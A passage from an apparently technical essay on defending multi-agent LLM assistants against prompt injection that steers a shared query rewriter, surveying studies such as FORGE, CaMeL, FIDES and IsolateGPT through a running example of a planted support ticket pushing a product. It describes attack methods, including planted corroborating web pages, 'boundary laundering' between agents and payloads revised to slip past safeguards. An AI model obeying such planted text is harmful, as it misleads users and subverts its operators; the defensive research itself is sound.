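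A shared rewriter also weakens cross-checking between two agents for the same reason. With independent rewriters, if one agent has gone wrong, the chance that a second has too is 5%, so the second will usually expose the error. With a shared rewriter, the chance is 50%. It would be higher if the agents ran on the same model and tended to obey the same instructions.

Giving each agent its own rewriter isn't enough to produce the figures in the right-hand column, because the rewriters may not fail independently. Four copies of one model that read the same three tickets will all receive the same planted line and will probably respond to it similarly. Suppose two rewriters each fail in 10% of runs, but the second fails in 70% of the runs in which the first does. Both then fail in 7% of runs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

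No one seems to have measured that overlap for query rewriters. The closest evidence comes from *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026), in which agents passed political judgments from one to the next. An agent repeated the position it received 76% of the time when it ran on the same model as the sender, and 53% when it ran on a different one. These agents worked in sequence, so the result doesn't show how often parallel rewriters would fail together, but it does suggest that copies of one model are poor checks on each other. Using different models should reduce the overlap, though a ticket that misleads one may still mislead another if both have to read it.

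### Changing only the list of subquestions

A poisoned page can damage a report by changing the searches, by giving the writing agents false material, or both. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects in an experiment that provides the closest causal evidence on the effect of a bad query alone.

One attack used planted web pages against gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that writes long reports. The agent's planner runs a first search on the user's question, reads the results and divides the question into subtasks. The software then searches the web for each subtask, and a language model writes a short report on what it finds. Another model call combines these into the final report. The list of subtasks is a rewritten query that several later steps depend on, and anyone whose page appears in the first search can influence it. The planted pages contained no instructions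 for the agent, so the attack steered the queries without passing an instruction through them.

Pan and colleagues used 25 questions from five categories. For each, they chose a false account of the subject and prepared five documents supporting it. Each document supported one part of the account and cited the other four, so that together they looked like independent sources reaching the same conclusion. In one example, the user asked about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. According to the planted documents, the mainstream magnetic approach had failed and "sonofusion" was taking over. The planner added a subtask on sonofusion, and in that run 77% of the subtasks and 86% of the retrieved documents favoured the attacker's account.

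Pan and colleagues simulated competition from real websites. For each subtask, a search service returned a set of real pages, and the researchers added one to five of their own. They ranked the combined set and kept only as many pages as the search had returned, so each planted page had to displace a real one. The test left out other obstacles, such as a search engine's preference for established sites, and the researchers regard the web results as an upper bound.

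To measure the damage, they took 30 claims from each finished report. A separate model judged whether each claim matched one in the planted documents, in which case it counted as infected. The model also sorted the claims into five types, with heavier weights for those that the researchers expected to influence readers more:

- 4 for a fact that a reader could check
- 5 for a recommendation
- 6 for a judgment of quality
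- 7 for a claim about cause and effect
- 8 for a framing claim, which sets how the reader understands the whole subject

Write $w(c)$ for the weight of claim $c$, and let $\text{infected}(c)$ be 1 if the claim is infected and 0 otherwise. The score, which Pan and colleagues call PRISM, is

$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_c \text{infected}(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}.$$

In a report with one factual, one causal and one framing claim, the weights add up to 19. If only the framing claim were infected, PRISM would be 8/19, or 42%, although only one of the three claims came from the attacker. The researchers chose the weights themselves and didn't test them on readers, but five other scoring schemes gave the same overall trends. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the model's decisions on whether a claim was infected.

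In ordinary runs, average PRISM rose from 12.6% with one planted document to 26.4% with five. The share of retrieved documents that were planted also rose, from 23.7% to 52.3%, as did the share of subquestions that matched the attacker's account, from 21.7% to 29.6%. Because both shares rose, these runs can't show whether the documents or the subquestions caused the increase in PRISM.

The researchers therefore saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and runs with five. They gave each list to the later stages and varied how many planted documents the searches could find. The table gives the average PRISM over all 25 questions.

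| Source of the subtask list | One planted document in the searches | Five planted documents in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, adding four more planted documents made no difference because the searches rarely covered the attacker's subject. Switching to the second list, which had the system run the attacker's queries, raised the score by 8.7 percentage points with only one planted document. Adding the other four raised it by a further 6.7 points.

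Pan and colleagues give no margins of error for the table, so its small differences need some caution. The top-left and bottom-right cells use the same settings as the ordinary runs, which scored 12.6% and 26.4%, but are 1.5 and 3.1 points higher. Repeated runs can evidently differ by a few points. The list's 8.7-point effect is well outside that range. The researchers also replaced whole lists, so the experiment can't show whether one bad subtask is enough or several have to point the same way.

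The size of the effect also depends on the software. On a subset of ten questions, the full attack reached 38.5% in gpt-researcher, compared with 15.9% in DeerFlow and 7.5% in Perplexica, two other research agents. Perplexica keeps fewer search results and filters them more heavily, and for some questions almost no planted documents got through.

More rounds of research did not steadily increase the damage. With three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% as the number of rounds rose from one to four. But the infected claims in shorter investigations tended to repeat the attacker's general view of the subject, while those in longer ones presented its details as established facts. Readers might overlook a false premise several pages into a report even if they would notice a slanted introduction.

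The router assistant's three queries correspond to the saved list. Removing a few Veldo pages from the web results would not restore the missing search for a setting. Pan and colleagues' defence therefore acts on the list, by giving the agent the user's original question again whenever it plans new searches.

### Measuring spread from agent to agent

In gpt-researcher, the infected subtasks led directly to parts of the report. In other systems, an error has to pass through a series of agents, each of which could stop it. Bappy and colleagues, Paul and Nandy, and Wang (2026) all measured this kind of spread. Wang's *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* used four agents that planned a task, carried it out, refined the work and validated it. The three studies' percentages are not comparable because each study counts something different as a success.

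| Study | System | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bappy and colleagues | Ten agents, tested with three models | Injected text passes through at least two handoffs and no agent flags it | 61% to 72%, depending on the model |
| Paul and Nandy | Six agents analysing financial documents, tested with three models | The targeted agent does something outside its permitted role | 48% through a poisoned document, 31% on average through messages between agents |
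| Wang | Four agents in sequence | A judging model decides that the output reflects the injected content | 40% at the start, 75% by the last stage |

Whether the Veldo attack counts depends on the definition. If the recommendation passed unnoticed from the ticket agent to the drafting call and then to the checker, Bappy and colleagues would count it, and Wang's judge probably would too. Paul and Nandy might not, since recommending a product could be within a support assistant's permitted role. A low score on their measure would therefore be weak evidence of protection against a steered query.

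Each result also has weaknesses. Bappy and colleagues describe prompt injection as the most effective of their four attacks, but they report lower success rates for it than for the other three, whose rates range from 76% to 86%. Their finding that injected text typically passed through four to six handoffs is more useful here, because it suggests that later agents seldom stopped it. Paul and Nandy report only the highest rate among their three models, and they revised payloads that failed in early rounds until they got past the target's safeguards, so their figures describe a determined attacker facing the most vulnerable of those models.

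Wang's attack entered through altered system prompts and the names under which agents register their tools, not through a query. He also withdrew several statistics from earlier versions of the paper because the surviving records couldn't support them. One of his smaller tests is still relevant to the Veldo. Llama 3.1 8B corrected the planted claim that the capital of France was Lyon every time. But when Wang planted a preference or instruction instead, the model was still following it ten turns later in all ten trials. Wang suggests that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training but has nothing to check a preference against. Some other models accepted the false facts too, so this protection depends on the model.

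Wang and Mannby's experiment contradicts Bappy and colleagues' conclusion that the structure of a system matters much more than the choice of model. Wang and Mannby gave coding agents 180 questions about invented facts, each with a genuine record and at least one forged one. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it accepted one set of forgeries in 1 of 180 cases. When it handed the reading to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, the system accepted them in 75 cases, and when it handed the reading to a second copy of Opus 5, the system accepted them in none. Part of Bappy and colleagues' argument is a formula for the probability of success that has no term for the model, which assumes their conclusion instead of testing it.

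The smaller model's summaries accounted for part of the difference. Opus 5 always detected that the forged record lacked a reference number found on every genuine one, but Haiku's summaries included this detail in only 96 of 180 cases. A short finding from the router assistant's web-search agent could cause the same problem. It would keep most of a bait document away from the rewriter, but might also omit details that would make a careful reader doubt the page.

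A strong model doesn't guarantee safety either. The main model in Codex gave the wrong answer in 172 of 180 cases when it faced a different forgery, a notice claiming to correct an earlier record, and no weaker agent contributed to the error. In separate simulations, five models that combined other agents' work repeated a corrupted agent's error in 751 of 757 trials, although they almost never made the error alone. The router assistant's drafting call similarly combines other agents' work.

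An agent's position also affects how far it can spread an error. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction to the first of three robot agents affected each of the other two in 60% of runs. Agents influenced only those that came after them in the shared prompt. The test had only five runs, but a rewriter comes before every agent that uses its queries, so it can spread an error the furthest.

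### When the influence fades

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that when agents plan long tasks, early errors compound over later steps. Hsu and colleagues found a case in which the opposite happened.

In one experiment, agents in chains of three gave their positions on whether officials in Taiwan should lose their posts in the 2025 recall votes, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour). When only the first agent read ten social media comments, most of which supported recall, its average position moved by 0.171. The second agent's position moved by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, 54% less than the first's. Giving the comments to every agent made the influence last longer.

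Every agent also had the same background material on each official, which the attacker hadn't selected and the comments could not change. When an agent received a position that conflicted with its own reading of this material, it changed that position 42% of the time, usually by more when the disagreement was larger.

Agents that share a rewriter may have no independent evidence. The web-search agent searches with the steered query, so the pages it reads will tend to support the attacker's choice of subject. The drafting call then compares findings from agents that all used queries from the same source. The policy agent's query was sound, so its finding is independent of the planted line, but it concerns the warranty and can't show that a setting would have solved the problem. Independent evidence helps only if it covers the question that the attacker changed, and even then it isn't always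 enough. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the models were given the right material and still copied wrong answers.

In another version of the test, Hsu and colleagues measured how far the second and third agents moved from the positions they took on the background material alone. The average movement was 0.097 when each agent passed on its position, its confidence and a written reason. It fell to 0.021 without the reason, and to 0.067 with the reason but without the numbers. Most of the influence therefore came from ordinary prose, which is also how search agents usually report their findings.

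That influence was hard to see. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons restated a claim from the comments. The rest still moved in the attacker's direction, with more negative wording but no borrowed argument that a reviewer could trace. For the same reason, someone searching the assistant's logs for the text of ticket 4471 could miss a steered query.

An assistant can give a correct reply even when one of the queries behind it was bad. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) describes errors in shared information that stay hidden because the first question doesn't depend on them, then cause a wrong answer when a later question does. If the customer had asked only about his warranty, the assistant could have answered correctly despite a web query about the Veldo. But if it keeps its queries and findings in the conversation history, the rewriter will read them again when he asks how to improve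 the signal.

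## Isolating the rewriting step

If text from outsiders can't affect the rewriter, a planted ticket or web page can't change the query that the agents share. A developer can keep such text away from the rewriter completely, or let document content reach it only through a channel too narrow to carry an instruction.

### What full isolation means

Take a fixed user question $x$, including the user's earlier messages, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be any two sets of untrusted documents. A rewriter $R$ is fully isolated if, for every possible query $q$,

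$$P(R(x, d_1) = q) = P(R(x, d_2) = q).$$

The definition compares probabilities because the rewriter's wording varies between runs. If $d_1$ is empty and $d_2$ contains ticket 4471, adding the ticket must not make any query more or less likely.

Computer scientists call this kind of property noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a version for programs that call language models, in which changing data labelled untrusted can't influence any value the program would accept as trusted. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) consider the equivalent rule for secret data too restrictive for general-purpose agents, because an agent that had read a secret could then do almost nothing visible to outsiders. A rewriter can meet the standard more easily because it has one small task and the user's question is available before the system retrieves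 anything.

A developer can also confirm full isolation by tracing the rewriter's inputs through the code. If no untrusted text enters the prompt or affects when the rewriter runs, the equation holds for any model and any attacker, which testing with sample attacks can't establish.

Full isolation doesn't stop direct injection, because the attacker's words are then part of $x$. It also doesn't protect the agents that read the search results. A clean query about weak signal may retrieve ticket 4471, and the agent that answers from it may follow the planted line.

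### Let the rewriter read only the user's messages

The simplest way to fully isolate the rewriter is to give it only the developer's prompt and the user's own messages. This excludes retrieved passages, first-round findings and stored notes, as well as the assistant's earlier answers, which may quote any of these.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a CV-screening assistant in which a model writes subqueries from the recruiter's request and the job requirements, and search software returns the most similar CVs. Since the model never reads a CV, an applicant can't plant instructions in one to lower someone else's ranking. Applicants can still raise their own ranking by matching the likely subqueries, which they can guess from the job advertisement. If the developer adds a step in which a model summarises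 the top CVs, planted instructions can take effect there. The paper bases these claims on the design and reports no experiment.

Isolating the rewriting step deprives it of useful context. The router assistant could no longer pick up "firmware 4.2" from old tickets and would have to rely on a staff glossary for such terms. It would also struggle with "What about the second one?" if the list was in its own previous answer. Systems that search repeatedly lose the most, because their later queries depend on what they have already read (Luo, Chen and colleagues, *Security of Deep Research Agents*, 2026).

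This protection fails if the user pastes in the attacker's text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the same warning about his own design, which trusts everything the user enters. A separate field for pasted text would help, but the search may need a code from the error log a customer pastes in.

### Give it no tools, memory or secrets

A rewriter doesn't need a search tool, stored memory or secrets to turn a question into a query. Without a search tool, a rewriter like PraisonAI's can't read an outsider's web page before it begins rewriting. Without stored memory, it can't pick up an instruction left behind by an earlier conversation. If it has access to secrets such as account numbers and access keys, an attacker who gained control of it could have it put them into a web query, which would send them outside the company to the search provider.

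These limits reduce the damage a compromised rewriter can do, but they don't prevent the compromise. Paul and Nandy restricted each agent to the tools its role required and enforced the limits outside the model. In their tests, this blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but indirect injection still succeeded in 34% of attempts, down from 43%. A rewriter works entirely by producing text, so removing its tools leaves an attacker's main route open.

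The rewriter also can no longer look up an unfamiliar product name, and it may still leak private information. If a customer includes her address in a complaint, the rewriter could copy it into the web query even without an attacker.

### Fix the form of its output

A schema is a fixed description of the form an output must take. For the router assistant, it might require three fields, one for each search, with at most 12 words in each and no text outside them. Constrained decoding can enforce the fields by preventing the model from producing tokens that would break the schema, and ordinary code can check the word limit.

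The schema excludes long instructions and extra messages to particular agents, but it can't make a free-text field safe. An order to recommend a Veldo fits easily into 12 words, and so does a steered query for Veldo boosters.

In Paul and Nandy's system, checks on every message between agents reduced indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. The checks combined a schema, a length limit and a classifier trained to detect instructions, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The attackers also used a fixed set of texts, and an attacker who could study the checks would probably do better. Some attacks got past even the full set of defences by encoding instructions in forms that the schema accepted.

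A tight word limit can also reject legitimate queries. A customer with an unusual combination of devices may need more than 12 words, and HyDE would exceed the limit because it searches with a whole hypothetical document.

### Use the query only for searching

The rewritten query $x'$ should go to the search software, and the models that answer and check should receive the user's original question $x$. The answerer then uses $x$ and the passages that $x'$ retrieved, as in the Rewrite-Retrieve-Read formula. Even if $x'$ contains an instruction, no model reads it as part of its task.

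In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when one agent's output becomes another's instructions. They built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, a design in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted a request in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

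The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted request, in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and added the email to its plan. The researchers call this failure "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

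They also prove that protecting agents individually can't solve the problem in general. In any system with at least two such agents and a source of untrusted data, some user request will cause an agent to put that data into an agent's instructions. The proof assumes only that agents can perform ordinary combinations of steps, such as reading from a tool and passing on the result.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested five models with 949 attacks on each:

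| Protection | Average attack success | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents was a case of boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to a model might still succeed. The experiment involved delegated tasks, not query rewriting, but a rewriter also produces text that other agents act on. Using its query only as a search key is a simpler form of the same separation.

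Using the original question takes some extra processing, since each agent may need the customer's earlier messages to understand it. The developer must also tell each agent which part of the question to handle. If a query has been steered, the answerer will still lack the passages that the search missed, even when it has the original question.

Giving every agent the original question also conflicts with a defence against malicious users, because it exposes all the agents to direct injection. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' "context-minimisation" pattern, the system turns a user's message into a database query and then removes the message before a model writes the reply. A customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount can't influence the final wording, because the model writing it never receives the attempt. A developer therefore has to decide whether documents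 or users pose the greater threat. The router assistant only gives advice, so a customer who manipulates it mostly harms their own answer, while a planted ticket can harm many other people. Passing on the original question makes sense there, but might not for an assistant that can issue refunds.

### Give each agent its own rewriter

Separate rewriters help most when they have different inputs. The policy agent can search without customer tickets, so its rewriter doesn't have to read them, even if another rewriter does. A planted ticket could then affect the ticket search without reaching the policy search.

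*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to assistants that use apps from different developers. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads every app's instructions and data. A ride-sharing app could therefore include an instruction to inflate a competitor's fare whenever the user compares prices. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model and memory. A trusted hub sends requests to the right app and controls communication between apps, with the user's permission.

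This arrangement restricts what one app can see or change in another. It doesn't protect an app's model from malicious text in that app's own data. On benchmarks of app use, IsolateGPT performed the same functions as a version without isolation and added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of requests. Wu and colleagues tested apps rather than query rewriters. A later paper, *AgentSys* (2026), groups IsolateGPT with CaMeL among defences that work outside the model to protect the system. Its own design isolates agents by managing their memory as a hierarchy.

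With separate rewriters, the router company would need three model calls instead of one, and the rewriters would gain little independence if they all read the same tickets. Separation also adds little if every rewriter reads only the customer's messages, because no planted document can reach any of them. The extra calls are worthwhile mainly when some rewriters must read untrusted text and others don't need to.

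### Pass document content as a choice from a fixed list

Sometimes a good query depends on a document. After a failed search, for example, the rewriter may need information about what went wrong. A separate model with no tools or other privileges can read the findings and return a number, a yes or no, or one item from a list written by the developer. Ordinary software checks this value before passing it to the rewriter.

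The router company might write a list of 16 items, such as "results concern another model", "results lack a firmware version" and "no problem found". Let $V$ be the item chosen, $D$ the untrusted documents and $Q$ the rewritten query. The documents can affect the query only through $V$, so the information that passes from them, for a given question, is

$$I(D; Q \mid x) \le H(V \mid x) \le \log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}.$$

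Here $I$ is the information that the query reveals about the documents, and $H$ is the uncertainty about which item the reader will choose. A planted document of any length can only select one of 16 versions of the rewriter's input. This limit applies to each round, so three rounds allow at most 12 bits, or 4,096 sequences of choices.

For comparison, a free-text field of ten words from a 10,000-word vocabulary can carry about 133 bits. The name "Veldo" alone takes about 23 bits if every letter is equally likely. An attacker can't introduce the name in one round unless the developer has put it on the list.

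The limit restricts how much information gets through, but not how much harm that information can do. If one of the items were "customer needs a signal booster", an attacker could use a planted ticket to select it with a single choice, so every item has to be acceptable even when an attacker picks it. The list is short enough for a tester to check this by running the rewriter with all 16 items and inspecting the queries. The drawback is that the rewriter can't receive a fact its developers didn't anticipate, such as the version number of firmware released yesterday.

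In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents on this principle. The model that reads untrusted text can pass only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from a fixed list to the model that acts. Their shopping agent writes its first search query from the user's request alone. It then judges products from customer reviews, where an attacker might plant an instruction. The reading model converts each review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is.

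Each score can take 11 values, so a review passes at most about seven bits. The agent also works from the median scores, so a single dishonest review can't easily change the outcome. A developer could do something similar with tickets by having the reader classify each one separately and using an item only if most tickets agree on it, so that two genuine tickets that agree would outvote a planted one.

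Jacob and colleagues report that their injection attacks never succeeded against the protected shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents. Their attacks on the shopping agent targeted the step where it reads reviews, not the step where it writes its search query. They also exclude attacks that only give a model false information, so a protected agent could still act on a misleading score. Whole numbers also need upper and lower limits, since a very long number could encode text.

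### The dual LLM pattern and CaMeL

The idea of a separate, unprivileged reader comes from Willison's 2023 proposal. In it, a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The quarantined model reads it and writes a summary, which the controller stores as another variable. The privileged model sees only the variables' names, so text planted in the email can't make it use a different tool. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when software can verify it, as with a category from a fixed list.

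This guarantee doesn't fully protect query rewriting. The privileged model could call a web search on a variable's contents, and the controller would insert the words "Veldo booster" that the quarantined model had taken from ticket 4471. The plan would be unchanged, but the attacker would have influenced the query. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes the general weakness that untrusted text can still influence the quarantined model's output, and adds that the pattern can't handle tasks whose steps are specified in untrusted data. Willison reported no measurements and called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use.

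Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to build on the pattern and fix a flaw in it, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes could cause the quarantined model to extract a different address. The privileged model would then send the document there.

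In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads any untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Values derived from the meeting notes therefore remain linked to them. A policy can then allow emails to known addresses but require the user's approval for an address taken from the notes.

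Under such a system, the router company could write a policy that blocks web searches containing terms from customer tickets. It would need this policy because CaMeL guarantees only that outside text can't add steps to the program, and a search for the Veldo uses the same step as a search for router settings. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison worries that users who are asked for approval too often will start giving it automatically.

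Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four others. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels in multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The researchers used no policies beyond fixing each agent's plan, so a system that also restricted search terms might complete fewer tasks.

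Other follow-ups refine the checks. Before a plan runs, CaMeLoT checks whether the plan obeys rules about the order of events. *Conflux* (2026) tracks principals (the parties behind each piece of information), whereas CaMeL tracks capabilities. The paper also lists PACT, which records the source of each argument in a tool call. For a search, this record could show that the query contained text from a ticket. These papers study agents that carry out tasks with tools, and the published tests of CaMeL don't include a query rewriter.

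### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, also labels data by its source and by who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it in a variable but leaves trusted fields visible to the planning model. This gives the model more information than hiding everything would.

The planner can also query a quarantined model about a variable and specify the type of answer. For instance, a user might want the assistant to check three emails and create an event if one contains a meeting request. The planner needs only a yes or no to continue. FIDES attaches the type to the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries one bit, and reject untrusted free text.

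FIDES guarantees that its policies will catch direct flows of data. It doesn't achieve noninterference, because untrusted data may still influence which tools the agent calls, and an observer could learn something from those calls. Costa and colleagues' main policy requires trusted inputs for "consequential" actions. In query rewriting, this policy would stop a steered query only if developers classified search as consequential, which they may not do because a search changes nothing.

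The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack tasks. 152 attacks genuinely succeeded against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o, and none did against FIDES with its policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with the same policies but without FIDES's hidden variables.

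| Task area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same policies. A company deciding whether to add protection would instead compare FIDES with the unprotected agent. With the four areas weighted equally, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. Some of that loss is intentional, because certain banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file that the policies treat as untrusted. Completion also depends on the model. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 68% with o1, a model trained to reason at length, and 41% with GPT-4o.

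Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of the version they evaluated, so their results don't test passing values from a fixed list. They didn't test query rewriting either. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the planner has the policies and labels in advance, so it can avoid steps that the system would block. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. For example, a customer could confirm that she wants the assistant to search for a product named in an old ticket.

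### Six patterns for application designers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable protection with current models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and restricting what each can do after it reads untrusted text. The table applies their six design patterns to a query rewriter.

| Pattern | How it works | What it would mean for a rewriter |
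|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from predefined actions and never sees their results | It picks from a set of prewritten queries. Outside text has no effect, but unusual questions fit badly |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | An outsider can't add a search, but may change the words of a planned one |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One planted ticket can change only its own classification |
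| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles outside data only through variables or restricted values | Fixed-list values limit an outsider's influence. Free text inserted from a variable doesn't |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before the system processes outside data | The program's steps stay fixed, but the search terms may not |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before later steps | A malicious user has less influence on the reply, but the answerer loses the original question |

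The patterns guarantee different things, and the paper recommends combining them. It discusses their drawbacks through ten case studies but doesn't measure them. In one case, a model turns a patient's description of symptoms into a database search. The designers consider replacing the free-text description with a structured form that has no open-ended fields. That would leave no room for an injected instruction, but it would work only if a rigid form could describe the symptoms. This case and the CV assistant come closest to query rewriting, but neither has several agents sharing the result. Paul and Nandy similarly criticize the patterns for not addressing what happens when one agent trusts another's output. Jacob and colleagues' typed values and Peters-Gill and colleagues' separate channels extend the approach to cases that the original patterns handled poorly.

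### The poisoned ticket in a rebuilt assistant

The router company can rebuild its assistant using the first four choices. The new rewriter reads the customer's messages and a glossary written by support staff. It has no access to tools, stored memory or account data, and it returns three queries of up to 12 words each. Search software runs those queries, and the agents receive the passages it finds along with the customer's messages.

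The customer with weak signal in his upstairs bedrooms asks again whether the warranty covers the problem or whether he can fix it by changing a setting. Ticket 4471 is still in the archive.

| Component | Receives | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | The customer's messages and the staff glossary | It writes "R2 router warranty weak signal", "R2 weak signal upstairs resolved" and "R2 router settings weak signal upstairs" |
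| Policy-document agent | The customer's messages and policy passages | It returns the correct warranty terms |
| Ticket-archive agent | The customer's messages and matching tickets, including 4471 | It reports what helped other customers, but may repeat the planted recommendation |
| Web-search agent | The customer's messages and pages about R2 settings | It finds a setting that may improve the signal |
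| Drafting call | The customer's messages and the three findings | It explains the warranty and the setting, and may also mention a Veldo |
| Answer checker | The draft, the customer's messages and the findings | It can reject a draft that omits the setting, but may accept the Veldo because a finding supports it |

The planted line can no longer affect any of the three queries, so the customer should learn about the setting that the earlier reply left out. The line can still reach him through the ticket-archive agent, which reads the ticket to answer his question, but the attack is now limited to that agent's finding instead of the whole search.

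The customer whose router dropped its connection every evening may get a slightly worse search than before. Unless staff have already added "firmware 4.2" to the glossary, the rewriter has to search for "R2 disconnects since update", which may not match the manufacturer's page.

The second round of queries changes more. If the checker rejects a draft, the rewriter can see a fixed notice that the search failed and its own first queries, which came only from the customer's messages and the glossary. Documents can influence whether the notice appears, so this round isn't fully isolated, although the notice carries only one bit. Because the rewriter doesn't learn what the first search found or missed, its new queries may repeat the same mistake in different words.

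## Keeping repeated searches tied to the user's question

The rebuilt assistant's second round is weak because the rewriter gets no information about what the first search found. This matters little for a support assistant that usually answers in one round. But a research agent may search dozens of times before it writes a report, and each query is supposed to build on what the agent has already read. Luo and colleagues describe a planner that, after each round, may follow up a finding, switch perspective, look deeper into one source or stop. All of these decisions depend on text that outsiders wrote.

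Write $x$ for the user's question and $d_1, \ldots, d_t$ for the documents from the first $t$ rounds. The next query is then

$$q_{t+1} = R(x, d_1, \ldots, d_t).$$

Fully isolating the query from the retrieved documents would mean that their contents could never change it, which would defeat the purpose of searching again. Suppose that, according to the router manufacturer's page, weak signal affects only R2 units with a "revision C" antenna. A good second query would include "revision C", a term that can only come from the page. An attacker's page can get "Veldo" into the query in the same way.

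### Fixed plans and adaptive plans

Some designers respond by settling as much as possible in advance, as CaMeL and other plan-then-execute agents do.

*IPIGuard* (2025) also plans every tool call at the start, and it acknowledges two limitations. Some calls need values that only an earlier call can provide, and a static plan works poorly when later steps depend on earlier responses. The system handles the missing values by recording which calls depend on which and filling in the values as the plan runs. In a search agent, this lets retrieved text influence later searches, which the plan was supposed to prevent. For example, if the plan includes a search for whichever antenna revision the first page mentions, whoever wrote that page chooses the search term.

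In *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues object that fixed plans are brittle even without an attack. A missing software package or an outdated interface can stop the task. They want agents to revise their plans and security policies as they work, and they accept that untrusted data will then influence both. If a model has to judge a proposed revision, they would show it a short structured description of the change and no text from the environment. *DRIFT* (2025) similarly argues for rules that change during the run and a validator exposed to as little untrusted text as possible. Xiang and colleagues suspect that an attacker who adapted to DRIFT could still steer it.

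They also explain why fixed plans do so well in published tests. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require the agent to change its plan or policy. Research consists mostly of changing the plan, so a good score on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a fixed plan would work for it. They argue for adaptive designs, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't show that such a design can resist a determined attacker.

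In *ActGuard* (2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it might use next, and an audit compares its next call with that prediction. The agent doesn't predict what it will ask the tool to do, because that depends on text it hasn't read yet. This makes the audit nearly useless for detecting query steering. A research agent's next tool is almost always search, so a query about the Veldo would match the prediction as well as a query about router settings.

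Luo and colleagues argue that fixing the plan can protect only actions with side effects, such as sending a report or writing to a file. It can't protect the direction of research, because a research agent has to change direction in response to what it reads to be useful. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) offers terms for this distinction. An agent has control-flow integrity if outsiders can't add actions to its plan. It has data-flow integrity if they also can't influence which permitted branch it takes or the critical details of its external actions. A steered search leaves control-flow integrity intact, unlike an injected instruction to send an email.

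A research agent can have a fixed set of permitted actions and still choose its searches as it goes, so both sides of the dispute can be right. The harder problem is keeping those searches tied to the user's question.

### Root query anchoring

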